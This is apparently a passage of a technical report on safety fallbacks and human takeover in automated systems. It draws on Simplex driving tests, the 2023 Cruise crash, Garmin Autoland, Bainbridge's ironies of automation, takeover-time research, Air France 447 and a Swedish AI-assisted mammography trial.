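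Bansal and colleagues measured this drawback in simulation. They made a learned driving system miss a parked obstacle, then compared the system alone with two versions of Simplex, running each ten times. When the obstacle was in the vehicle's lane, the system alone hit it every time, and both versions of Simplex stopped the vehicle every time. When the obstacle was in a neighbouring lane, the vehicle did not need to react.

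| Protection | Collisions, obstacle in lane | Routes completed, obstacle in next lane |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Earlier Simplex version | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| New version using lane detection | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The earlier version made an emergency stop for anything nearby. The new one uses the learned system's lane detection to check whether an obstacle is in the way. If the obstacle is in the next lane, it usually just eases off the accelerator. This removed most of the needless stops without adding collisions.

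The improvement makes the safety layer depend on lane detection, which is part of the system it is supposed to check. Bansal and colleagues prove that this preserves the original guarantee if lane detection is independent of obstacle detection. They forbid the safety layer from using anything that feeds into obstacle detection, because a single fault could otherwise disable both. If lane and obstacle detection fail together, the new version is riskier than the old one. In these tests, both used the same camera and lidar data, so bad weather might well affect both. The experiments also assumed that lane detection was correct.

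Needless stops can also be dangerous. Suppose a limit triggers 2,000 needless emergency stops for every crash it prevents, and one in 1,000 of those stops leads to a rear-end collision. The limit then causes two crashes for each one it prevents. If better sensors reduce the needless stops to 200, it causes one crash for every five it prevents. The safety of a stop also depends on the fallback.

People may also respond to false alarms by weakening the limit. Uber delayed emergency braking by a second to reduce false alarms, and its car in Tempe, travelling at 44 mph, covered almost 20 metres in that time. The designers of Auto GCAS dealt with false alarms by making the system act as late as it safely could, which accurate terrain data made possible. Wan and colleagues generalize this trade-off. Under the same safety requirement, a more precise estimate of the situation never shrinks the set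 of permitted actions and often enlarges it, so better sensing can reduce needless stops without loosening the limit.

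## Safe states and automatic fallback

When a limit rejects a command or a monitor raises an alarm, the machine still has to do something. Step 3 of the argument assumes that a fallback can bring the machine to a safe state, but what counts as safe depends on the machine.

### When stopping is safe

A system is fail-safe if a failure leaves it in a safe state, usually switched off or at rest. A fail-operational system keeps doing its job after a failure. In degraded operation, a system keeps running with less speed, range or function than normal.

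Trains are mostly fail-safe. On many of them, air pressure in a pipe keeps the brakes off, so a burst hose or a broken coupling applies them automatically, and signals hold back the trains behind. But passengers on a train that catches fire in a tunnel are often safer if the driver continues to the next station, where they can get out.

An aircraft can't stop in the air, so something has to keep flying it until it lands. A ventilator must also keep running, because it breathes for the patient. Many ventilators open a valve to room air if they fail, but this helps only patients who can breathe unaided. The machine therefore also sounds an alarm, and staff take over with a hand-squeezed bag.

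An automated insulin pump normally adjusts the dose using readings from a glucose sensor. If the readings stop, it can switch to a preset rate instead of shutting off. Stopping insulin altogether could make the person seriously ill within hours, whereas the preset rate is roughly right on an ordinary day. But that rate is too high for someone whose blood sugar is already falling after a long run.

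A system that has to keep running after a fault needs more equipment than one that can shut down. A two-channel system has to shut down when its channels disagree, as the revised MCAS on the 737 MAX does. A three-channel system can keep running by following the two that agree. Suppose that each channel has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing during a one-hour flight, that failures are independent, and that mechanics repair every fault before the next flight. The two-channel system shuts down on about one flight in 5,000. The three-channel system loses its majority on about one flight in 33 million.

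A shutdown every 5,000 hours would be a nuisance on a train, but it could be fatal on an airliner a few metres above a foggy runway. The standards for automatic landing in very low visibility require double or triple redundancy, according to the aviation news service The Air Current. This redundancy protects against broken parts, but not against a design mistake that all the copies share. Such a mistake stopped both the UK's flight-planning system and its backup.

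### The minimal risk condition

*Minimal risk condition*, a 2020 entry in the glossary of the British standards body BSI, defines the driving term as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash. Despite the name, the risk does not have to be minimal in any objective sense, as Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*.

A car can reach this condition in several ways. ISO (2024) divides the manoeuvres into stops in a traffic lane and stops on the shoulder. In a straight stop, the car only brakes. In an in-lane stop, it also steers to stay in its lane. The standard sets test procedures only for the straight and in-lane stops. GlobalAutoRegs's summary of UN drafting work adds leaving the highway and driving to the nearest parking spot.

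The right choice depends on the fault and the surroundings. In BSI's examples, a car with a minor sensor fault on a highway might pull onto the hard shoulder, while a slow city shuttle with a damaged forward lidar might stop immediately. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019), an industry paper, recommends parking outside the traffic lanes but allows a stop in the lane when the car can't do better. For instance, a car that has lost main power may drain its reserve battery in slow traffic before it reaches the side of the road.

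Designers can therefore rank several safe states and match them to different faults, as *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* recommends. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, had such a scheme, which it described in an accident report filed with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024).

| Fault | Planned response |
|---|---|
| Minor, with no hazard | Finish the day's work, then go for repair |
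| Tolerable fault in a safety system | Finish the trip under stricter limits, then return to the depot |
| Fault that threatens the ability to drive | Pull over to a safe place at the side of the road |
| Partial loss of the main driving system | Slow gradually on the backup system, steering clear of places such as intersections |
| Total loss of the main driving system | Brake quickly to a stop in the lane |

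The first two responses are degraded operation. The other three end in a stop, and each requires less of the car than the one before it.

At level 3 of driving automation, a person must be ready to take over on request and then decides whether and how to achieve the minimal risk condition, as the table of roles in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation* shows. At level 4, the automated system must achieve it without help.

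### Smith's argument for a floor

In a post published by Stanford CIS (2022), the law professor Bryant Walker Smith argues that the distinction between level 3 and level 4 driving automation disappears unless someone defines a minimum standard for the stop. Under SAE J3016, which defines the levels, the minimal risk condition can vary with the type of failure, the operational design domain and the conditions at the time. Smith argues that this makes the definition of level 4 circular, because if the minimal risk condition is whatever state the system can manage, any system that reliably stops has achieved it. A car that can only brake in its own lane when the driver ignores a request to take over would then count as level 4, although it has long been the standard example of level 3.

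Smith would split the term in two. The *attainable* condition is the best this automated system can do in its present state. The *expected* condition is what a working automated system should achieve, given the state of the rest of the vehicle and the road. At a minimum, the expected condition requires the car to stop outside the active traffic lanes unless the vehicle or the road prevents it.

Suppose a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic. No driver, human or automated, could get the car to the shoulder, so stopping in the lane meets both definitions. Now suppose a collision with a deer destroys critical sensors, and the system can't tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear. Stopping in the lane may be the best the system can attain, but it falls short of what is expected, because the rest of the car works and there is a shoulder to stop on. In Smith's terms, the automated system has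 failed.

Smith admits that the automated system is hard to separate from the rest of the vehicle. A brake actuator, for example, could belong to either. Smith's definition also conflicts with the industry paper, which counts a controlled stop in the lane as a minimal risk condition when several sensors give conflicting information. Under Smith's definition, that is a failure of the automated system, even if a forgivable one.

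Waymo's cars stopped in intersections and traffic lanes during the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, some of them while waiting for remote staff. Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a car that pauses in live traffic, where a human driver would not, is arguably level 3. The argument seems right as far as it goes, because a regulator has nothing to enforce if every stopped car meets the definition of a safe state.

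But the floor is a standard for judging the outcome, and designers should not program it into a car as an instruction to reach the roadside. After the deer strike, the car should stay where it is and its makers should accept that it failed. A car designed to stop only at the roadside may keep moving when it can no longer detect reliably what is around it.

### The Cruise crash of 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver waited side by side at a red light in San Francisco. When the light changed, both accelerated towards the far crosswalk, where a pedestrian had started to cross against the signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane, then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan's driver hit her at about 22 mph without braking, throwing her into the path of the Cruise car, and left the scene.

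Cruise filed the most detailed public account. The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote it for Cruise and General Motors, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent, which relied on data that Cruise supplied. Smith (2024) notes that the account covers Cruise's internal discussions at length but not General Motors'. The engineering findings are nonetheless unflattering to Cruise.

The Cruise car sent its first braking command a quarter of a second before impact and hit the pedestrian at 18.6 mph. To miss her, it would have had to start braking 0.78 seconds before impact, just as she landed in its lane. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too.

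Koopman puts more weight on the preceding seconds. The car had been tracking the pedestrian for over half a minute. It accelerated the whole time she was in its lane, because it predicted she would be gone when it arrived. Almost five seconds before it hit her, its predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but the software did not allow for one, whereas at least some human drivers would have slowed down.

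After the impact, the fallback made things worse. Cruise's software chose its response to a collision partly by where on the car the impact occurred, which it worked out from the positions of nearby objects just beforehand. The relevant lidar sensors had a view of only the pedestrian's raised leg, which stuck out towards the next lane, so the software recorded a side impact. This triggered an "outermost lane stop", in which the car moves to the edge of the road to get clear of traffic, instead of the emergency stop that a frontal impact would have triggered.

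The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not treat the position as a place to stop. The car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact and started moving again about a twentieth of a second later, with the pedestrian underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph.

A much cruder check ended the manoeuvre. The pedestrian's body resisted the car's movement and made the left front wheel spin. By 5.8 seconds after the impact, the left rear wheel was rotating so differently from the other wheels that the software diagnosed a fault and brought the car to rest three seconds later. Without this check, according to Koopman, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet. A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified them.

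Exponent found no broken hardware or software fault that could have contributed to the incident. In this report's terms, it was an edge case in the fallback. Pulling over after a minor side impact is a sensible rule, but it is dangerous when there is a person under the car. Several sensors indicated that there was, according to Koopman, but the software did not recognise the situation. A fallback is a fixed response, so the argument of step 1 applies to it too.

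The fallback also depended on the parts that had just failed, so it was most likely to go wrong when the car most needed it. It located the impact using the same object tracking that had lost the pedestrian, and it chose a stopping place from a faulty map.

Remote staff could not make up for this. They connected to the car within about five seconds, but it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that the car should have needed at least their approval before it moved. Exponent expected that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and not driven on without investigating.

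A car that waits for approval blocks its lane, and San Francisco officials had already complained about Cruise cars that held up traffic and emergency crews. But a rule that applied only after a collision would add few of these delays, since collisions are rare, and driving over an injured person is far worse than blocking a lane.

After the crash, Cruise staff showed regulators a video of it without pointing out the dragging, and poor internet connections probably kept some regulators from seeing the video properly. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. The crash is evidence about Cruise's design, and other companies' cars may select their responses differently.

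### Garmin Autoland

Unlike Cruise's fallback, which took over from a machine, Garmin's Emergency Autoland takes over from a pilot. American regulators first certified it in 2020. The Air Current traces the idea to a 1999 accident in which a Learjet lost cabin pressure, flew on for nearly four hours with an unresponsive crew, and crashed, killing the golfer Payne Stewart and five others.

A pilot or passenger can start Autoland by pressing a button. It can also start automatically, for example after a loss of cabin pressure or when the pilot has not touched anything for a long time. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024) sets out the sequence.

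1. The system waits for up to ten seconds after a button press, or two minutes after an automatic start, so that someone can cancel it.
2. It transmits an emergency code and a mayday message, and normally flies straight and level for 25 seconds.
3. It ranks the airports within 200 nautical miles, or within the remaining endurance if that is less, and picks one.
4. It flies an approach using satellite navigation, lands, brakes to a stop on the runway and, on some aircraft, shuts down the engines.

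A pilot can cancel it at any point by pressing the autopilot disconnect button.

Autoland's first complete use in a real emergency came on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers was climbing out of Aspen, Colorado, when it suddenly lost cabin pressure at 23,000 feet. The system started automatically, announced "pilot incapacitation" over the radio, and landed the aircraft near Denver. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) confirmed that the system had activated and that the pilot had lost contact with controllers, according to ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025).

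Neither pilot was incapacitated, and FlightGlobal confirms that both were conscious and prepared to take over. According to the operator's statement in AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025), both put on oxygen masks immediately, then chose to leave the system on while they monitored it. They were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains and did not know why the cabin had lost pressure. The operator also blamed the "binary (all-or-nothing)" design of the emergency systems, which meant the pilots could either cancel Autoland and do everything themselves or leave it on and do very little.

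The Air Current reports that the pilots could talk only on the emergency frequency unless they cancelled Autoland. In the radio recordings, the tower controller treated the aircraft as having no radio. The system kept broadcasting that the pilots were incapacitated, because none of its fixed messages covered a crew that was awake.

The landing therefore shows that Autoland can choose an airport, fly to it and land in bad conditions outside a test. The pilots might have landed safely themselves, so it is unclear whether the system saved anyone.

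The distinction matters because the FAA certified Autoland on the assumption that nobody could fly the aircraft. A crash is then so likely that even an imperfect system is a great improvement, so Garmin could meet a lower standard of reliability than the one for airliners' automatic landing systems. Suppose, with invented figures, that Autoland crashes once in 100 emergencies. If the pilots are unconscious, it reduces the chance of a crash from nearly 100 percent to 1 percent. If they are awake and would crash only once in 1,000 such emergencies, leaving it on raises their risk tenfold. If ice, cloud and lack of oxygen have raised their own chance of crashing to one in 20, they should leave it on.

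The pilots in Colorado had little information to make that comparison. Garmin would not tell The Air Current which requirements regulators had relaxed. The flight manual supplement did not mention that the system can't break off a landing and try again. Garmin told The Air Current that it is learning from the event, and the FAA opened an investigation.

In October 2026, Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, still counted only one recorded real-world activation. One success is weak evidence of reliability, because a system that failed half the time would have an even chance of succeeding on its first attempt. Confidence in Autoland therefore has to rest mainly on Garmin's analysis of possible failures and on flight tests, which began in 2014.

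### Tests for a fallback

A fallback should be reachable from every state the system can enter. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium asks that a car be able to make a controlled stop anywhere in its operational design domain, even if the road floods or someone attacks its software. Suppose a car loses its main power at 120 km/h. Braking at a gentle 3 m/s², it needs about 11 seconds and 185 metres to stop, so the backup supply has to run the brakes, steering and essential sensors for at least that long. The consortium adds that whatever then holds the car still should not need power.

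Autoland does not fully pass this test, because its safe state is on the ground and it can't get there without a satellite signal. According to the FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview*, written about the first certified aircraft, the system keeps flying straight if it loses the signal and does not try to land until the signal returns.

The fallback should also be independent of whatever failed. Cruise's pull-over manoeuvre was not independent. The wheel-speed check that finally stopped the car was much closer, because it worked without recognising a person. Some small aircraft carry a parachute for the whole airframe, which needs no navigation signal, airport data or runway. The manufacturer Cirrus credits its version with saving 270 lives, according to The Air Current. The trade-off is that the pilot can't control where the aircraft lands, because it drifts with the wind.

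Finally, a fallback should be safe for bystanders as well as for the people on board. Autoland has no information about other aircraft or people and vehicles on the runway, and it will land even if the runway is blocked. It relies on its radio messages and on controllers to clear the way. This worked in Colorado, where one broadcast gave 19 minutes' notice and the tower held back other traffic. Nobody clears the way for a car on a city street, and Cruise's car started its manoeuvre too quickly for anyone to intervene.

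Even a car that stops at once and stays still can fail this test. Its passengers may be safe while it blocks an ambulance. An operator that counts only collisions will overlook that harm.

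## Handing control to a person in time

Step 4 of the argument relies partly on a person taking control, which works only if the person can do so in the time left. Cruise's remote staff connected to the robotaxi in San Francisco within about five seconds of the collision, but the car was already pulling over. A driver or pilot on board has the controls within reach and should be able to take over faster.

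### Four stages of a takeover

The person has to notice a problem or a warning, understand what is happening, decide what to do, and act. To act, a driver may first have to put down a phone and move their hands and feet back to the controls. The stages don't always come in that order, since a startled driver may brake before looking for the reason.

Suppose a car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) warns its driver 7 seconds before it would hit a stationary obstacle. The obstacle is then 210 metres away, and the car needs 75 metres to stop when braking at 6 m/s². The driver therefore has only the first 135 metres, or 4.5 seconds, to notice, understand and decide.

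If a car would hit an obstacle in *T* seconds at its current speed *v*, and can brake at *a*, the driver has to start braking within *T* − *v*/(2*a*) seconds. At 30 m/s on a dry road, a 10-second warning leaves 7.5 seconds and a 3-second warning leaves half a second. On a wet road, with braking at 4 m/s², a 7-second warning leaves 3.25 seconds. The driver can start steering around the obstacle later than that, but first has to check that the next lane is clear.

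### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) gave the classic argument that automation makes it harder for a person to take over. The paper is mainly about process plants, with some examples from aircraft. Bainbridge uses "irony" to mean an outcome that is the direct opposite of what people expected.

Bainbridge argues that designers may regard operators as unreliable and try to remove them, but still need someone to do the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection that includes dealing with abnormal conditions, so the operator has to handle the edge cases, often with little support.

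The same operator now gets less practice. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing around the target. This skill fades without use, as does knowledge of how the plant behaves. Someone who has only watched the plant for years may therefore perform like a beginner when they have to take over. Operators usually take over because something is wrong, which calls for more skill than normal operation. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time depended on people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have those skills.

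Operators also have to watch for something that rarely happens. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little on it changes. Designers therefore need an automatic alarm, but then someone has to notice if the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

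Finally, someone who has not been controlling the process lacks an up-to-date picture of it. Bainbridge describes manual operators who came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who has to act at once has no time to do this and must decide on minimal information. Bainbridge concludes that automation gives people a task that only someone already in control could do. The most successful systems, which rarely need help, may therefore need the most spending on training.

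Bainbridge's paper is a short argument that draws on other people's experiments. A road also gives a driver more to look at than a quiet control panel gives an operator. The argument does not imply that automation makes a system less safe overall. Suppose a person working by hand makes a serious error once every 1,000 hours, while an automatic system needs a takeover once every 10,000 hours and its out-of-practice operator fails at half of them. The automatic system then has a serious failure once every 20,000 hours, one-twentieth the manual rate. Bainbridge's argument is strongest against the assumption that operators will rarely fail at a takeover. Designers who assumed a 1 percent failure rate in this example would have expected only one serious failure every million hours.

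### Situation awareness

Engineers usually call the lack of this picture a loss of situation awareness. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, divides situation awareness into three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. Looking back at the road restores only the first level. A driver who looks up from a phone may see brake lights at once but take longer to realise that the lane is blocked, and longer still to foresee that the car behind is about to pull out.

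In 2025 Endsley condensed this research for the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society into *AI Guardrails for Human Use*, a page of advice for high-consequence systems. *AI Guardrails for Human Use* warns that people can't effectively make up for an AI system's limits when they are "out of the loop", or no longer actively involved in control. It advises designers to show users in real time what the system is doing, expose and avoid its biases, provide a safe fallback state, and test the person and the system together. Automation changes how people perform, so testing a good driver and a good machine separately can give misleading results. The page presents no data, but its call for a safe fallback state implies that human takeover should not be the only protection.

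### What the takeover experiments found

Researchers have timed thousands of takeovers, mostly in driving simulators. A participant rides in an automated car, often while reading or texting, until a hazard or takeover request appears. The researchers then measure how long the participant takes to brake, steer or press a button. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 such studies, with 4,556 participants and 520 average times. The overall mean was 2.72 seconds. A car at 30 m/s covers about 82 metres in that time.

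The individual averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In the slowest experiment, drivers had a 60-second countdown and used about a third of it. Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of conditions within the same study, to separate causes from such differences in design between studies.

| Change in conditions | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | 1.35 seconds slower |
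| Holding a device, such as a phone | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Visual task with hands free | 0.29 seconds slower |
| Request given, compared with none | 0.58 seconds faster |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | 1.00 second faster |
| Sound added to a purely visual request | 1.41 seconds faster |

The figures for closed eyes and for sound each come from five or fewer studies, so they are less certain than the others. The large effect of a handheld device fits one of the team's other experiments, in which drivers took longer to move their arms back to the controls than to perceive and process the warning. Age had no consistent effect.

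Drivers who have more time tend to use it, for example to check the mirrors or adjust their position. A short takeover time is therefore not always a good sign. In some studies, drivers who had little time or a heavy mental load responded quickly but dangerously, braking or steering hard.

Many studies stop timing a takeover as soon as the driver turns the wheel by 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal a tenth of the way. An average takeover time of 2.72 seconds is therefore the time to a first action, which a driver can take before understanding the situation.

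### The slow tail

Crashes depend less on the average driver than on the slowest ones. Suppose two groups of drivers both take 3 seconds on average to respond, with a standard deviation of 1 second in the first group and 2 seconds in the second. If their response times follow a log-normal curve, which has a long tail of slow responses, about 1 driver in 700 in the first group takes longer than the 7.5 seconds that a 10-second warning allows, compared with about 1 in 29 in the second.

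Zhang and colleagues found that takeover times varied more in conditions where the average was longer, so the average gives some information about the slowest responses. But studies left out participants who never responded. If 98 of 100 drivers take over after 2.5 seconds and the other two never react and crash, the published mean is still 2.5 seconds.

Small samples can't reveal rare failures either. Many of the studies tested about 20 people. If all 20 respond in time, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. To show that fewer than 1 driver in 1,000 fails, researchers would need to test about 3,000 drivers and see no failures. Zhang and colleagues mention drivers slower than the 99.999th percentile, such as someone asleep at the wheel. Testing at that level would take about 300,000 drivers.

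Only five of the 129 studies used real cars. A crash in a simulator hurts nobody, so drivers may respond less urgently. But participants usually know they are in an experiment and that something is likely to happen within the hour, while a commuter after many uneventful trips has no such reason to expect a problem. Drivers who could anticipate the request to take over responded about half a second faster, so simulator results may underestimate response times in ordinary use.

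### Air France flight 447

On 1 June 2009, two trained pilots acted within seconds of taking over their aircraft but never understood what was happening. The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board, cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic at night. The captain had just left the cockpit to rest. Ice crystals then probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, according to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, France's accident investigation authority.

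The automation responded as its designers intended. When its computers detected inconsistent speed measurements, the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, and the flight controls changed to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. An autopilot should not keep flying on unreliable speed measurements, but disconnecting it left two surprised pilots in control.

| Time after disconnection | What happened |
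|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The pilot on the right says that he has the controls, and soon raises the nose |
| 11 seconds | The other pilot says that they have lost the speeds |
| 31 seconds | The left-hand speed display is correct again |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning starts to sound continuously. The flying pilot selects full thrust but keeps raising the nose |
| 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
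| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea, killing everyone on board |

Airbus's procedure for unreliable speed readings was to switch off the automatic guidance and set known values of pitch and thrust. Neither pilot called for it. The nose would have stayed nearly level without input, so the flying pilot mainly needed to keep the wings level with gentle movements and set enough thrust. Instead the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. To recover, the pilots had to lower the nose.

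Both pilots noticed the failure almost at once, but the cockpit displays and alerts did little to help them understand it. The screen listed consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust, but showed no message that the speeds were unreliable. Guidance bars on the main displays disappeared and came back, and at times they indicated that the pilot should raise the nose. An unrelated altitude alert sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds.

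The stall warning then became misleading. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the data on the wing's angle to the air as invalid, and the warning stopped even though the aircraft was still stalled. Lowering the nose, which was the correct response, made the data valid again and restarted the warning. At least twice, the pilot responded to the warning by raising the nose, which stopped it again.

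The crew of Flight 447 was not unusually careless or untrained. All three pilots had practised handling unreliable speed readings in a simulator within the previous year, but without the flood of messages that appeared that night. The co-pilots had not been trained to use the procedure or fly manually at high altitude. BEA also examined 17 similar events and found that crews rarely used the procedure and often doubted the stall warning. Those crews survived, so a weak response to this failure was common and only rarely led to a crash, as it did on Flight 447.

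A handover is safer if the machine stays stable until the person is ready. According to the BEA, the safety plan assumed that a crew would first steady the aircraft and then diagnose the fault. When the pilots failed to steady it, they also lost the chance to diagnose the fault. The procedure consisted of fixed, safe values of pitch and thrust, so in principle the aircraft could have held them by itself for a minute while the pilots worked out what was wrong.

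### Attempts to improve takeover

Driver monitoring is meant to catch the few drivers who would take over very late or not at all. A camera can detect that a driver is asleep, has left the seat or is looking at a phone, as Uber's operator in Tempe often was. Suppose 1 driver in 200 would not respond to a request, and the camera catches 90 percent of these drivers early enough to wake them or stop the car. The failure rate then falls to 1 in 2,000, although the average takeover time hardly changes. A camera can't detect whether a driver who is looking at the road has understood the situation, a weakness it shares with Bainbridge's logbooks.

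Longer warnings give drivers time to understand the situation as well as take the wheel. Zhang and colleagues cite a review of 11 studies which found that less than 7 seconds was too short for a fully distracted driver, and a review of 17 studies which judged 10 seconds adequate. They recommend longer-range sensors and communication between vehicles to allow earlier warnings. It is easy to warn a driver early that an approved motorway is ending, but much harder to do so for an unexpected obstacle. To give 10 seconds' warning at 30 m/s, the car would have to recognise the obstacle from 300 metres away. In an edge case the system may recognise the problem too late or not at all, and Uber's car gave its warning only 0.2 seconds before impact.

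The one-second gain on a second takeover shows that practice makes people faster. But the two takeovers were usually close together and often alike, so this is weak evidence that a driver will remember the lesson years later or apply it to a different failure. BEA recommended regular exercises in manual flying and stall recovery, including at high altitude. Its account of flight 447 also shows how training can fall short when pilots know the scenario in advance. Bainbridge points out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so she would train operators in general problem-solving strategies.

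A person can also stay active instead of just watching. Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. Extra work alone is not enough. In one study she describes, computer advice made performance worse because operators still made every decision themselves and then had to check the computer as well. Some new BMWs make the driver confirm a lane change with a glance, which keeps the driver involved in a routine choice but may become a habit that requires little thought.

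Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, extend Bainbridge's criticism to the remedies, arguing that training, procedures, design and further automation can each increase the problem they are supposed to reduce. The stall warning on flight 447 was one safeguard that did so. That is a reason to test each warning with people who don't expect it, rather than to abandon warnings.

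### Level 3 cars by 2026

Level 3 cars are the most direct commercial test of takeover, because their drivers may look away from the road until the car alerts them to take over. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, the first such system on sale in the United States, gave drivers 10 seconds to resume control, according to EVMagz. It worked only in good weather and behind another vehicle. The trade publication WardsAuto adds that it worked only in California and Nevada, at up to 40 mph. At that speed, a car covers about 180 metres in 10 seconds.

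By 2026 the main manufacturers were withdrawing from level 3. S&P Global (2026) reported in April that BMW was dropping its level 3 system from the updated 7 Series and that Mercedes was expected to do the same with its S-Class and EQS. Stellantis had shelved its programme in 2025. The German systems cost €6,000 to €7,000, long worked only at up to 60 km/h on approved motorways in good weather, and often switched themselves off. Manufacturers also accept liability while a level 3 system is driving. Autohaus' *Autonome Auto-Zukunft* describes the German companies as giving up level 3 for the time being.

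These reasons are mostly commercial, so the withdrawals do not show that drivers failed to take over. Few cars were sold, so there is also little evidence that drivers succeeded. The narrow operating conditions are informative, though, because companies that had to accept responsibility for the driving started at low speeds, where a car travels less far in 10 seconds and a failed takeover does less damage.

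The replacements rely on people differently. Mercedes plans to introduce hands-free motorway driving at up to 130 km/h in Germany at the end of 2026 (Ashby, 2026, *Mercedes-Benz announces hands-free driving for Germany and the US*). This is a level 2 system, so the driver must supervise throughout and always be ready to take over. The driver may have to notice a mistake without any request from the car, which travels 108 metres in 3 seconds at 130 km/h.

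Level 2 has one advantage in the experiments, a shorter takeover time. With other conditions equal, Zhang and colleagues' statistical model predicts 1.62 seconds at level 2 and 2.15 seconds at higher levels. But these times are measured from when a hazard appears or a warning sounds, so they leave out the time a driver may need to realise that a car that has driven well for months is now making a mistake. Level 2 keeps the driver closer to the task but depends more on vigilance, which Bainbridge notes is hard to sustain when very little happens.

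Mercedes told WardsAuto that it is still developing a level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph, which would need backup steering, braking and power. At 81 mph, a car travels about 360 metres in 10 seconds, twice as far as at Drive Pilot's limit in the United States.

### How much time is enough

Bainbridge sorts failures by how fast they develop. If a failure becomes dangerous within a few seconds, the response has to be automatic. If designers can't make that response reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. People can handle a failure by hand if they can safely leave the process for several minutes while they work out what is happening. For failures that develop at speeds between these two, operators can gain time with thoroughly practised actions, provided they rehearse them often on a realistic simulator.

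The driving evidence broadly fits this division, although Zhang and colleagues caution that their averages can't establish a safe time budget. At motorway speed, a driver can't be relied on to stop the car after a 3-second warning, because braking has to start within half a second. A 7-second warning leaves 4.5 seconds to respond. An alert driver with free hands will often cope with that, but someone who was reading or texting can't be relied on to do so.

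Giving awake drivers ten seconds to take over is credible as a first resort, but only if the car stops automatically when they don't respond in time. Suppose a fleet makes 100,000 urgent requests a year and drivers respond too late to 1 percent of them. Without an automatic stop, that is 1,000 failures a year. A stop that works in 95 percent of those cases reduces the failures to 50.

A person given several minutes can regain enough understanding to make a real decision, but only if the machine remains stable in the meantime. The crew of flight 447 had more than four minutes before the aircraft hit the sea, but they needed to act in less than one minute, before it left the range of speeds and angles in which it could fly normally.

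## Referring cases to human reviewers

A radiologist who receives a difficult scan may have days to decide, so referral removes most of the time pressure that makes takeovers by human operators fail. But referral helps only if the reviewer decides the case better than the system would have, and if there are enough reviewers for the cases that arrive.

### A mammography trial in Sweden

The best evidence that software and people can share cases well comes from MASAI, a trial in Sweden's national breast-screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening in which a commercial AI system, Transpara, helped determine how many radiologists would read each one. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues,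 2025) describes the procedure.

1. The software gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist reads an examination that scores 1 to 9, and two radiologists read one that scores 10.
3. The radiologists know the score from the start. The software also marks suspicious spots on images that score 8 or more, but radiologists have instructions to look at these marks only after reading the images themselves.
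4. The radiologists decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. They can take a difficult case to a meeting where two radiologists decide together.

The software determined how much human attention each woman's images received, but it never cleared or recalled anyone by itself. Only 7 percent of examinations scored 10.

| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
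| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

With AI support, radiologists found 29 percent more cancers in 44 percent fewer readings. Some of the extra cancers could have been slow-growing ones that would never have caused harm, so the higher count alone does not prove that the screening was better. The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years.

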